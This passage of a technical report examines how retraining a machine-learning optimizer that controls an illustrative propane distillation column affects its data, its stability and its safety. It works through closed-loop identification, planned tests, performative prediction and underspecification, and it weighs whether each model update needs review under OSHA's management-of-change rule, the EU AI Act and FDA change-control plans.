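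Suppose one extra bar of pressure raises steam use by 0.5 tonnes an hour, and the retraining job estimates this effect from a week of 2,016 readings, which scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1 tonne an hour. If the pressure varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar, the standard error of the estimate is 0.074, which is small compared with the effect. A better optimizer that holds the pressure ten times steadier, at 0.03 bar, raises the standard error to 0.74, which is larger than the effect. About one retrain in four would then produce a model that predicts higher pressure saves steam.

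The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the job would need 100 times as much data to recover the original precision. Collecting that much would take 100 weeks, but the 90-day window covers fewer than 13. Readings taken 5 minutes apart also resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is greater in both cases.

Feedback creates a second difficulty. The controller reacts to disturbances, so its actions become correlated with them. Abdalmoaty (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, calls this a central problem of learning from a system under control. Suppose a model version sets reflux at 70 tonnes an hour on cool days and 50 on hot ones. The pressure is 16.0 bar at 15°C and 17.3 bar at 39°C, even with the lower reflux. The stored readings then show high pressure alongside low reflux. A model without air temperature as an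 input would learn that cutting reflux raises the pressure, and an optimizer that used it would add reflux on hot days, when the condenser is least able to remove heat.

Adding air temperature to the inputs solves this only if reflux sometimes differs at the same temperature. Otherwise the two always move together, and the data can't separate their effects. Heat exchangers have a similar problem. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) points out that a quantity that can be determined from a test without feedback can't always be determined once a controller is running.

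Ordinary closed-loop data can sometimes be enough to identify a process, though. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows this for a linear process with a known controller, if the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the process. A plant can't assume that its neural network and distillation column meet these conditions.

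### The commercial cooling trials

The best-documented example of these problems comes from buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, describes live trials on two cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every 5 minutes, a learned controller chose setpoints and decided which equipment to run. The team retrained it daily on all the data collected so far, which grew by only about 300 samples a day.

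Early versions of the model were useless for choosing a setpoint because their predictions didn't depend on the control actions. The rule-based controller that previously ran the plant had kept many settings the same throughout the data, so a network could predict energy use with low error from the weather and the building's load alone.

The team found the fault by changing one action at a time in the model's input and checking whether the prediction changed as cooling experts expected. It built a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Choosing the inputs more carefully improved the score but sometimes raised the prediction error, which the team accepted. The team also trained only on data from the learned controller, discarding about ten times as much data from the old one.

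The learned controller produced richer data because it explored. Ten networks with different starting weights predicted the result of each possible action, and the differences between their predictions were used to measure uncertainty. About 95% of the time, the controller chose the action with the best predicted result after a penalty for uncertainty. The other 5% of the time, it favored promising actions for which the predictions differed.

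The energy savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The comparison was careful for a live trial. The old and new controllers ran on alternate days, and the team discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load. But each trial lasted three months, too short to test the fixes separately, so the explanation for why the old data did harm remains a hypothesis.

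Low prediction error was also misleading when Rebello and colleagues retrained two networks for the worn absorbing material. The network that broke the purity limit had almost the same error in methane purity on held-out samples as the one that respected it, 0.57 against 0.51 percentage points. The worse network's held-out samples came from the same mix of conditions as its training data, so they couldn't show how it would perform once the material was fully worn. For the depropanizer, this is a good reason to have the evaluation gate check the direction of the model's responses and test the model under conditions chosen independently of the training data.

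The trials also show how a model can learn to compensate for a faulty sensor. One chiller's temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have put the water 2°F over the limit until the controller adjusted. A recalibration at the depropanizer could have the same effect, so the update team needs to know about it before the next shift, well before the next retrain.

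Exploration was tolerable in these buildings because the team permitted small, occasional violations of limits on measurements such as water temperature. If the learned controller broke a limit by too much or found no permissible action, the old controller took over until an operator switched the learned one back on. On a column, by contrast, a single exploratory pair of setpoints could cause flooding.

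These trials are also some years old, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still classes them as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites newer data center results, with savings of 14 to 21% from a 2025 deployment trained on stored data. It also recounts criticism of Google's earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy, which was not peer reviewed and which others could not reproduce from what Google had published.

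### Planned tests and their hazards

A plant can produce the missing variation with a planned test, in which somebody moves a setpoint up and down on a schedule that doesn't depend on what the column is doing. This breaks the correlation between the setpoint and the disturbances. On the illustrative column, alternating the pressure between 15.7 and 16.3 bar restores the standard deviation of 0.3 bar, so a week of testing provides as much information as about 100 weeks of very steady operation.

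Tests can sometimes be short. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) describes a cooling controller that learned enough to run a data center after a few hours of small random steps, each kept within a fixed range.

The hazards depend on where the column is when the test starts:

- With reflux at 60 tonnes an hour, a pressure of 15.7 bar gives a vapor load of 19.6, or 89% of the flooding load. With reflux at 70, the same pressure gives 22.02, just past flooding at 22.0.
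- If the running version normally sets 16.8 bar, an upward step of 0.3 bar leaves the permitted band and comes within 0.4 bar of the alarm.
- On a hot afternoon with the condenser at full capacity, the pressure no longer follows its setpoint. The test then produces very little information and distracts the operators from a column that needs their attention.

Starting a test is therefore another control action for the STPA team to analyze. It can be unsafe to skip a test after new trays are installed, to run one at high reflux, to start before the column has settled after a startup, or to let a test continue into the hottest part of the day. The data scientist knows which data the model lacks, but the process engineer should set the size of the steps, and the operator must be able to stop the test immediately.

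Sampling methods from simulation studies need care at a real plant. Rebello and colleagues collected new samples by varying each operating setting by up to 40% around its current value. For the depropanizer, with reflux at 60 tonnes an hour, that range would be 36 to 84, while its band is 50 to 70. In one of their runs, 5 of the first 30 samples never reached steady operation, and the software discarded them. At a plant, operators would have to bring each of those disturbances under control.

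There is research on doing this more gently, including the 2025 work on designing closed-loop experiments that keep disturbances to the output within set limits. But nobody could responsibly test the column at a reflux of 70 in air at 39°C, so data on those conditions have to come from the simulation or from records of a past trip.

### When each version shapes the next version's data

The optimizer's choices determine which conditions appear in its future training data. For example, a retraining job might use only the latest week of data during a hot month. Version A sets high reflux and causes several alarms. Version B, trained on that week, keeps reflux low, and the week is quiet. Version C's training data contain no evidence against high reflux, so it returns to high reflux. The versions keep alternating even though each one fits its training data correctly.

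Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied when repeated retraining does settle. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. In their notation, θ is the set of model weights and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using them. Each retrain chooses the weights with the lowest average loss, or penalty for error, on data from the previous version. Three numbers determine whether their guarantee applies:

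- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data distribution can shift for each unit of change in the weights.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is a minimum curvature. If it is above zero, the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point.

Each retrain multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. For example, if γ/β is 0.5 and ε is 0.4, the factor is 0.8, and after ten retrains at most 11% of the original distance to the stable model remains. If ε reaches γ/β, convergence is no longer guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining then alternates between models forever, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the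 field, confirms that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the conditions fails.

A neural network at a process plant fails several of the theorem's conditions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same, so the loss has many equally low points and can't be shaped like a single bowl. The theorem also requires that the same model produce the same distribution of data whenever it runs, but the weather and the depropanizer's condenser change. A tiny change in the weights can also decide whether the SIS trips and shuts off the steam, after which the data look completely different.

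So nobody can calculate ε for the depropanizer and declare weekly retraining safe, but the theory can still guide decisions. Convergence is more likely when the model's behavior changes little from one version to the next, and when the training data include some that the latest version did not shape. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a weaker condition for convergence when a fixed share of the data doesn't respond to the model. If planned tests supplied a quarter of the data, the permissible sensitivity would rise by a third.

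Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from several earlier versions of the model converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on data from the latest version alone. This result favors a long data window, but a long window risks U2, the unsafe control action in which most of the window comes from before a condenser fault. The data scientist can partly resolve this conflict by selecting old readings by equipment state as well as by date.

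Even if retraining converges to a stable model, that model may still be unsafe, because "stable" means only that retraining on the model's own data returns the same model. For example, a version might always set reflux too high in hot weather, while operators always switch it off in time and the cleaning rules delete the few bad readings. The remaining data would not show the error, so each retrain would reproduce it. An overcautious version can persist in the same way, because the plant never runs at the setpoints that would show the version is wrong.

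Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. They show that the two are close together under certain conditions. But an optimal model minimizes only the loss the team chose. If that loss is prediction error, a model can be both stable and optimal while the column operates close to its flooding limit.

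### Learning new conditions without losing old ones

The version that the approver promoted on 1 June could not handle a hot day, although the August baseline could. If a network loses an ability like this because training on new data overwrites what it had learned, researchers call the loss catastrophic forgetting. A model trained from scratch on 90 cool days cannot handle a hot day either. Continual learning is the study of how to keep adapting a model without losing earlier abilities.

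In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested learned controllers on simulated robots whose circumstances changed repeatedly. One robot had to stay below a speed limit while it lost a leg, got it back and later lost a different one. Existing methods generally could not stay within the safety limits and also retain earlier skills. Two new methods, which build on penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, helped only partly.

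Those experiments were easier than controlling a plant in two ways. The controllers were told when conditions changed, whereas a plant's controller is not told when a condenser fouls. The safety limits also applied only on average, so a controller could occasionally break them, but in a plant even one flooded column is an incident.

Research closer to process plants still focuses mostly on keeping predictions accurate. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) compares ways of updating an industrial neural network after drift, including retraining all its layers, retraining only the last one and combining several models. According to the paper, continuous online learning adapts quickly but is prone to forgetting. Rebello and colleagues used a retrained network to choose operating points, but they did not test it on a real plant or under a return to earlier conditions.

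The most practical remedy for the depropanizer is probably the simplest one, replay, in which the retraining job adds a stored set of older readings to every training run. The set should include readings from hot days, periods of high reflux and the approach to any trip. It needs an owner, because new trays or a larger condenser can suddenly make the readings wrong, and a job that replays them automatically would keep training each new version on data from equipment that is no longer there.

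## Deciding when a model update needs management-of-change review

The choice of which old readings to replay, the data window and the size of each correction all affect how the column runs, even though nobody changes a pipe or a valve. The plant would hold a documented review before a fitter replaced a valve with one of a different size. Under a 1992 US rule, whether a weekly retrain needs the same review depends mostly on what counts as the optimizer's design specification.

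### The rule and its exemption

The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), issued the rule as part of its process safety management standard. According to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the standard applies, with a few exceptions, to a process with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas in one location. The illustrative depropanizer exceeds that threshold. Its condenser produces 80 tonnes of liquid an hour at normal reflux, so a drum that holds five minutes' worth contains 6.7 tonnes.

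Paragraph (l) of the standard, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), requires employers to write and follow procedures for managing change. These must cover any change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a process, as well as alterations to facilities if they affect a process under the standard. The paragraph exempts only "replacements in kind", and the standard defines one as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Before any other change, the procedures must address five matters:

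1. the technical basis for the change
2. its impact on safety and health
3. modifications to operating procedures
4. the time period necessary for the change
5. the authorization it requires

Before the affected part of the process starts up, the employer must also inform and train the process's operators and any maintenance or contract workers whose tasks the change affects. If the change alters the operating procedures or the process safety information (the written record of the plant's chemicals, technology and equipment), the employer must update them. These duties were unchanged in the eCFR text of 13 August 2026.

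The duty to inform people before startup is hard to apply to a model, because the column is already running when the release approver promotes a new version. A sensible reading is that the optimizer is the affected part, so operators should hear about a new version before it writes its first setpoint. A notice on Monday morning reaches only the crew on shift, but a crew returning on Thursday after days off needs it too.

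### Safety review before startup

The standard also requires a pre-startup safety review when an employer modifies a facility enough to change the process safety information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, reviewers must confirm that equipment matches its design specification, adequate procedures are in place, the plant has met the management-of-change requirements and operators have finished their training. That deadline fits a new vessel better than a new model. The equivalent deadline for a model update is just before the new version starts writing setpoints.

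Whether an update triggers management-of-change review depends partly on how fully the plant has documented its control system. In a letter, OSHA (1992) said it expected employers to include loop diagrams, flow charts and narrative descriptions of control and interlock systems in their process safety information. If the depropanizer's narrative lists the optimizer's inputs and limits, adding an input changes that information and so triggers a review. If the narrative is only "an optimizer adjusts reflux and pressure", almost no update will trigger one. A plant can therefore avoid reviews by describing its control system vaguely, so anyone checking its management-of-change system should read that description early.

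### What OSHA has published about software

Appendix C of the standard, which is nonbinding guidance, lists "computer program revisions" among the equipment changes that MOC covers, along with changes in alarms and interlocks. MOC can therefore apply to software changes. Whether it applies to retraining is less clear, because a program revision in 1992 meant new code, and retraining doesn't change the code.

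According to the same appendix, changes in process technology can result from "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality", which an optimizer routinely makes. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, training material on OSHA's website, also includes computerized systems and process limits.

*Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard* (Keith, 2024) adopted for Alaska OSHA's current enforcement directive, which took effect in January 2024. In a reply in that directive about maintaining a level control system, OSHA says the process safety management standard covers basic process control systems, programmable controllers and safety instrumented systems that can affect the process. An optimizer that writes setpoints to a distributed control system seems similar enough to be covered too, but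 none of the directive's nine main questions on management of change mentions software.

OSHA appears to have published no interpretation on retrained models, and the closest it has come is the 1992 letter. But it may have cited an employer over a software change without writing a general interpretation, so the plant's lawyers should search OSHA's citation records before relying on the exemption. A clearer definition is unlikely to arrive soon, because OSHA (2023) told a correspondent that adding definitions to the standard would require rulemaking, which was then at its earliest stage.

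### Related rules in the US and Europe

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.75, for preventing accidental chemical releases. The copy published by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, has the same exemption and five matters as OSHA's rule, in nearly the same words. J. J. Keller's *Management of change* also shows matching duties to inform, train and update documents. A plant's decision about whether a model update needs review under OSHA's rule will therefore mostly hold for EPA's.

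Washington and California go further for refineries. Since 27 December 2024, the Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change* (2023) has required employers to consider whether a change creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one, and to use qualified people and methods suited to the hazard, complexity and type of change. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* defines a change as "any alteration" in things such as process chemicals, technology and procedures. California held a hearing on amendments in January 2026, but the department's page on the proposal gives no effective date.

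The Seveso III Directive, the European Union's main law on major chemical accidents, requires review based on a change's possible consequences. If a modification to an installation or process could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the operator must review its safety management system and safety report, update them where necessary and inform the authority in advance. The directive has no exemption for replacements in kind. A retrain that has no significant effect on those hazards falls below the threshold, but someone has to establish that it has none.

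IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in process plants, requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies an SIS, except for like-for-like replacement. Changing the optimizer's model doesn't modify the SIS. But the standard also requires plants to compare how often the SIS has to act with the rate they assumed when they chose its reliability. If weekly model versions push the pressure to 18.5 bar twice a year instead of once in 10 years, that comparison should show the increase, but only after some trips.

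### Is a retrained model a replacement in kind?

Suppose the retraining job runs the same code on newer data and produces version 42. The case for exempting it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A replacement in kind is a replacement that satisfies the design specification.
2. The optimizer's design specification consists of its code, inputs, objective, setpoint limits and acceptance test.
3. A routine retrain leaves all of these unchanged, and the new version passes the test.
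4. A routine retrain is therefore a replacement in kind and needs no MOC review.

The definition comes directly from the standard. Someone should check whether the code, inputs, objective and limits stayed the same, which anyone with the release records can do. If a new release of a software library fills in missing data differently, the code has changed even though nobody on the update team wrote any.

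The dispute is over what belongs in the specification. Under OSHA's 2024 directive, for example, replacing a gasket with another that satisfies the original specification is a replacement in kind, but using one with a different material, composition, shape, size or design requires MOC. No two gaskets are identical, and nobody reviews the small differences that the specification allows. One view is that a model's weights are like the exact arrangement of fibers in a gasket, and only the specified properties matter.

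Supporters of the exemption can also point to how operators are treated. OSHA writes in Appendix C that operators need flexibility to run the process safely within its established parameters, and that running outside them requires MOC. An operator may therefore raise the depropanizer's pressure setpoint from 16.0 to 16.8 bar without filling in a form, and it seems odd to require one when software makes the same change.

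The case for reviewing a model update is that it may meet its specification without being equivalent to the version it replaces. A gasket's material and dimensions determine whether the joint leaks, so a gasket that meets its specification should seal. The people who reviewed the optimizer's hazards relied on which setpoints it chooses in which conditions. If the code, limits and test don't determine those choices, version 42 could satisfy all three and still choose different setpoints from version 41.

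This argument requires the specification to guarantee whatever the hazard review relied on, a condition that isn't in the regulation. A lawyer for the plant could fairly object to adding it, but without some such condition, an employer could exempt almost anything by writing a loose specification, such as "a valve that fits the pipe".

The comparison with operators is harder to answer. One difference is that an operator raises the pressure once, while watching the column, whereas a model version makes 2,016 writes a week, many in conditions that nobody considered when approving it. More importantly, freedom to move within limits is safe only if every combination of values within them is safe. On this column, a reflux of 70 tonnes an hour and a pressure of 15.0 bar are each permissible, but together they cause flooding. An operator can learn to avoid that combination from training and a written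 procedure, but a retrained model may reflect neither.

Whether retraining needs management-of-change review depends on what the original hazard review assumed. If the reviewers assumed the optimizer could choose any permitted pair of setpoints at any time and still found the column safe, their conclusion did not depend on its weights. Retraining it would then be a replacement in kind both formally and in substance. The depropanizer's reviewers could not have concluded that the column was safe under any permitted setpoints, because their estimate that the pressure would reach 18.5 bar once in 10 years depended on the August baseline cutting reflux in hot weather.

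The plant can change this by moving the protection out of the model. The joint limit on vapor load deals with flooding. For high pressure, the plant could lower the maximum reflux as the air warms. The pressure stays at or below the 17.5 bar alarm if the propane condenses at no more than about 53.6°C, which gives

maximum reflux = 5 × (53.6 − air temperature) − 20

The formula caps the rate at 70 tonnes an hour when the air is at 35.6°C and 53 at 39°C. If the DCS enforces both limits, and a hazard review finds the column safe for any setpoints they allow, the plant has a good case for exempting routine retrains. That case depends on every fan running, because the 5 in the formula is the condenser's capacity per degree with all of them on. If a fan fails, the cap is too high until somebody lowers it.

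Without such limits, a routine retrain is better read as a change, although the wording of the regulation allows either reading and a court or an inspector might disagree. Reviewing every retrain doesn't have to mean a full hazard study each time, because OSHA's guidance accepts a checklist for changes whose effects are minor and well understood.

### Equal scores, different behavior

The claim that code, limits and a test don't determine a model's behavior is empirical, and machine-learning researchers have studied it under the name underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce several models that score equally well on test data but behave differently on other data.

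For example, if the air around the depropanizer never exceeds 24°C during a 90-day period, the condenser always has spare capacity and the DCS holds the pressure at 16.0 bar, whatever the reflux. A model trained on those days could learn that the pressure is always 16.0 bar, or that it stays at 16.0 bar until the condenser runs out of capacity and then rises. Both rules fit all 90 days perfectly, so details such as the random starting weights determine which one the model learns. At a reflux of 70 in air at 39°C, the first rule predicts 16.0 bar and the second predicts 18.9 bar.

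D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed the effect in real networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of models with the same code and data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Models that checked eye photographs for diabetic damage had similar accuracy on familiar camera types, but their accuracy varied much more on a type that was absent from the training data. The researchers found the same pattern in general image recognition and language tasks.

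These systems classified images or text, and none of them controlled equipment. Rebello and colleagues provide newer evidence from a gas-separation unit, which is closer to the depropanizer. The two networks they retrained for it had similar errors, yet only one met the purity limit. The networks were trained on different samples, so the seed alone doesn't explain the difference, but weekly retraining also uses different data each time.

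Adding cases to the acceptance test makes the specification more meaningful. If it includes the 39°C case, for example, the model that always predicts 16.0 bar will probably fail. But a defender of the exemption would have trouble relying on a bigger test alone, because the simulation may omit something, such as a fouled tray that nobody modeled. The number of combinations also grows quickly, though computing time is a smaller, manageable problem. Six conditions, such as air temperature, feed rate and the number of working fans, at five levels each make 5⁶ = 15,625 cases. At one minute per case they take 260 hours, more than a week, but twenty computers could finish in 13 hours.

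With little effort, the update team can also test whether the data determine the behavior that matters. They can train five models on the same data with different seeds and compare the reflux each one chooses at 39°C. If the values range from 50 to 70, the choice depends partly on the seed, and the version needs a closer review. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence, because five models trained only on cool days may all choose 70.

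### Five updates to the depropanizer

The table assumes that the column has its original separate limits on reflux and pressure, without the two extra limits.

| Update | Needs MOC review? | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining | Yes, usually by checklist | The hazard review relied on behavior that the specification doesn't fix |
| New input: a feed analyzer | Yes | A fault in the analyzer can now move the setpoints |
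| Halved penalty for approaching flooding | Yes | The column runs closer to flooding under the same limits |
| Upper pressure setpoint limit raised from 16.8 to 17.2 bar | Yes, with a hazard evaluation | The column may run where the reviewers assumed it would not |
| New architecture | Yes, with a hazard evaluation | Earlier tests may no longer cover the way the optimizer can fail |

**Routine retraining** is the only one of the five that could become exempt from review while the rest of the system stays the same, and only if limits outside the model make every version safe.

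The feed analyzer might improve the optimizer, since it measures propane in the feed before the column is affected. But a version that relies on it may choose a high reflux whenever the analyzer shows a lean feed. If the reading sticks there while a richer feed raises propane production from 20 to 24 tonnes an hour, a reflux of 70 at 16.0 bar gives a vapor load of 94 ÷ √17 = 22.8, above the flooding limit of 22.0. Technicians may also have calibrated the analyzer only as often as a monthly report required, so the review has to cover its maintenance as well as its effect on the model.

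A change to the **objective weight** is the easiest to overlook, because it may be one number in a settings file. Suppose raising reflux x tonnes an hour above 50 earns 24x − 0.4x² dollars an hour, and the objective subtracts a flooding penalty of w·x², where w is the weight. The objective is then highest at x = 12 ÷ (0.4 + w).

| Penalty weight w | Chosen reflux (t/h) | Share of flooding load at 16.0 bar |
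|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 65 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 70 | 99% |

Halving the weight from 0.8 to 0.4 uses up half of the remaining margin to flooding. In archived guidance for its Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognize employers with good safety records, OSHA states that a change in throughput needs an MOC procedure and belongs in the next scheduled hazard analysis. This gives some support for reviewing a new weight that pushes more material through the column, since it raises throughput.

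A higher propane price can have the same effect. If it raises the 24 in the formula to 36, the optimizer also chooses a reflux of 65, with the weight still at 0.8. Reviewing every price change would be impractical, so the original review should cover a range of prices. Price changes should then prompt a new review only when they go outside that range.

**Raising the pressure limit** is the clearest case. If an optimizer holds the setpoint at its upper limit, the change shrinks the margin to the 17.5 bar alarm from 0.7 bar to 0.3 bar. The measured pressure has a standard deviation of 0.3 bar in steady operation, so if the variation follows a normal distribution, the pressure is above the alarm threshold about 1% of the time with the old limit and 16% with the new one. Operators can't work with an alarm that sounds for a sixth of the day, so somebody will soon propose raising the alarm threshold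 too. OSHA's list of equipment changes includes alarm changes, and the two proposals belong in one review because each looks more reasonable if reviewers treat the other as settled.

If the operating procedures give 16.8 bar as the limit for the optimizer, a change to 17.2 bar needs MOC even if the process safety information stays the same. The information may stay the same, because 17.2 bar is still well below the safe operating limit of 18.5, and the standard may then require no pre-startup safety review.

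**A new architecture** comes closest to OSHA's phrase "computer program revisions" because it needs new code. It can also behave in ways the old tests don't cover. Suppose the new network uses the last six hours of readings, while the old one used only the latest. The evaluation gate starts each simulated case from a single set of readings, so it doesn't test how the network uses past readings or how it behaves in the first hours after a restart, before it has six hours of them.

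### Who decides, and what goes on the form

The US rule lets employers set out in their procedures who authorizes a change, and it doesn't specify who decides whether an update is exempt. In STPA, classifying an update is also a control action, and it is unsafe if someone labels an update "replacement in kind" when the new version behaves differently in a way that matters.

The update team shouldn't decide alone whether an update needs management-of-change (MOC) review, because its members want the version released. At the illustrative column, the data scientist states what changed, the process engineer states whether the limits and the assumptions of the hazard review still hold, and the MOC reviewer classifies the update. If they disagree, the update counts as a change. Software can do the simplest part by comparing the code, inputs, objective and limits with those of the previous version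 and blocking the label "routine" if any differ.

Reviewers also need to understand the change they are reviewing. Washington's requirement for qualified people makes sense for any plant, since an engineer who can read a piping diagram may not know what a training summary leaves out. OSHA's guidance suggests approvals from operations, maintenance and safety for complex changes. For a weekly retrain, the checklist is suitable only if the effects are both minor and well understood, and usually they are not well understood.

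The five matters in the rule translate into questions about the model fairly directly.

| Matter in the rule | Questions for the depropanizer's form |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why update now? What changed: weights, inputs, objective, limits or code? What dates and air temperatures do the training data cover? |
| Safety and health | What pressure and vapor load does the version produce in each gate case, and what did the reviewed baseline produce? Which assumptions of the hazard review does it affect? |
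| Operating procedures | What will operators see the optimizer do differently? When should they switch it off? |
| Time period | When does the version enter service? If the change is temporary, when does it end, and who checks that it ended? |
| Authorization | Who classified the update, who approved it, and was either of them on the update team? |

Each version is compared with the reviewed baseline because comparing it only with the previous version can hide a large cumulative change. If every retrain raises the usual pressure setpoint by 0.05 bar, each increase looks trivial, but 16 retrains raise it from 16.0 to 16.8 bar.

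The question about temporary changes comes from OSHA, which warns in its guidance that such changes have caused several catastrophes and tend to become permanent if they have no time limit. At the depropanizer, a temporary change could be an objective that favors output for one week to fill a large order.

OSHA states in the directive that employers don't have to document an MOC for a replacement in kind. A plant should still record a line or two on why it exempted each model update, so that others can tell a considered exemption from a forgotten review. The standard requires a compliance audit at least every three years, and weekly retraining produces about 156 versions in that time. With these records, an auditor can pick ten exemptions and check the reasons for them.

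How long a plant must keep MOC records for a model update depends on whether the update counts as an equipment change or a procedural change. Under the directive, the plant keeps records of equipment changes for the life of the process, as part of the process safety information. It needs to keep records of procedural changes only until the next update of the hazard analysis, which is due at least every five years. Since OSHA puts program revisions under equipment, keeping the records for the life of the process is the safer choice.

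### When the update team itself changes

If the owner cuts the update team from four people to one, or hands its work to a vendor, the way people control the column and the running model changes, even though both are the same the next day.

Fairfax (2009), who directed OSHA's enforcement programs, told the agency's regional administrators in *Management of Organizational Change* that an organizational change needs MOC if it leads, or could reasonably be expected to lead, to changes in process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. The examples include changes in staffing levels and staff experience, budget cuts, and contracting out that directly affects a covered process. OSHA repeated this position in the 2024 directive.

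In one of Fairfax's examples, a budget cut forces a maintenance department to inspect equipment less often. This changes the inspection procedure, so the plant must manage it through MOC. Similarly, if the update team's one remaining member retrains the model monthly instead of weekly, or no longer has time to read the operators' reasons for switching the optimizer off, a procedure that affects the column has changed.

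The argument depends on the plant having a written procedure. If the plant never wrote down how often to retrain the model or who reads the overrides, it can claim that the staffing cut changed no procedure. Plants should write these duties down while they still have the people who perform them.

Fairfax excludes changes to corporate or administrative staff whose duties have nothing to do with operations or maintenance. The exclusion shouldn't cover head-office data scientists whose model writes setpoints to a column, because their duties relate to operations, even though they may look like corporate staff on an organization chart. The memorandum interprets the existing rule and can't add obligations to it, which leaves some room for argument. Refineries in California have less room because the state's rule requires written procedures for managing organizational change (Insurance Journal,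 2017).

A good way to do this review is to go through the control structure and name a new owner for every responsibility and feedback arrow the old team had. Outsourcing tends to break the informal arrows. The old data scientist may have heard about a failed condenser fan over lunch, while the vendor's staff in another city receive only the stored readings. If the reviewers conclude that maintenance must notify the vendor of each fault, someone has to arrange this soon. Fairfax told inspectors to consider a citation where an employer had reviewed a change in response to a hazard but had not taken the necessary safety actions in time.

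The standard's separate contractor provisions require the employer, among other things, to evaluate contractors' safety performance and tell them about the hazards of the process. These provisions apply to maintenance, repair, turnarounds, major renovation and specialty work on or next to a covered process. It is unclear whether remote retraining counts as specialty work on the process, so the plant should put equivalent duties in the contract.

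The contract should also require the vendor to give the plant the objective, the input list and the test results for each version. The plant needs them because the standard requires an employer to make the information needed for hazard analyses and audits available to the people who carry them out, even if it is a trade secret. The employer can require those people to sign confidentiality agreements.

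### "Substantial modification" under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a model update may also need review under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk AI system, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The requirement applies to the depropanizer's optimizer only if the optimizer is high-risk, which it probably isn't.

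The optimizer might count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of gas, heating and electricity. A depropanizer in a refinery or chemical works doesn't obviously supply any of these, though the case is less clear-cut for a gas plant that feeds a public network. The second is as a safety component of a regulated product, such as machinery or pressure equipment, if an outside body must assess the product. Plants usually add an optimizer to a column that has been running for years rather than buying it as part of the pressure vessel.

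Both routes depend on the meaning of "safety component", and a plant can't be entirely sure that the optimizer falls outside it. The optimizer's purpose is economic, and the alarm, the SIS and the relief valve perform the safety functions. But the Act's definition also includes a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Read literally, that could include software that can push a column full of propane toward flooding. Calling the optimizer an economic tool in the contract would not necessarily exclude it, so an EU plant should get legal advice on its own installation.

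If the optimizer counted as high-risk, weekly retraining would not automatically require a weekly assessment. For systems that continue to learn in service, the Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original one. A US plant can do something similar under MOC by approving a plan for a defined range of retrains, as long as the plan specifies which versions fall outside that range.

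## Approving, releasing and reversing updates

If the depropanizer's owner treats every routine retrain as a change, one model will require 52 management-of-change (MOC) forms a year, and the reviewer may well soon be signing them without reading. The plant could instead review a plan for a series of updates once, in depth, and then check each version against the plan. US law already lets medical device makers work this way.

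### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorize a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency authorize a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 issue of the guidance has the same three parts.

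The description of modifications should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and specifies whether people or software will apply them and whether every device will get the same update. The FDA suggests limits on how much automatic updates can change.

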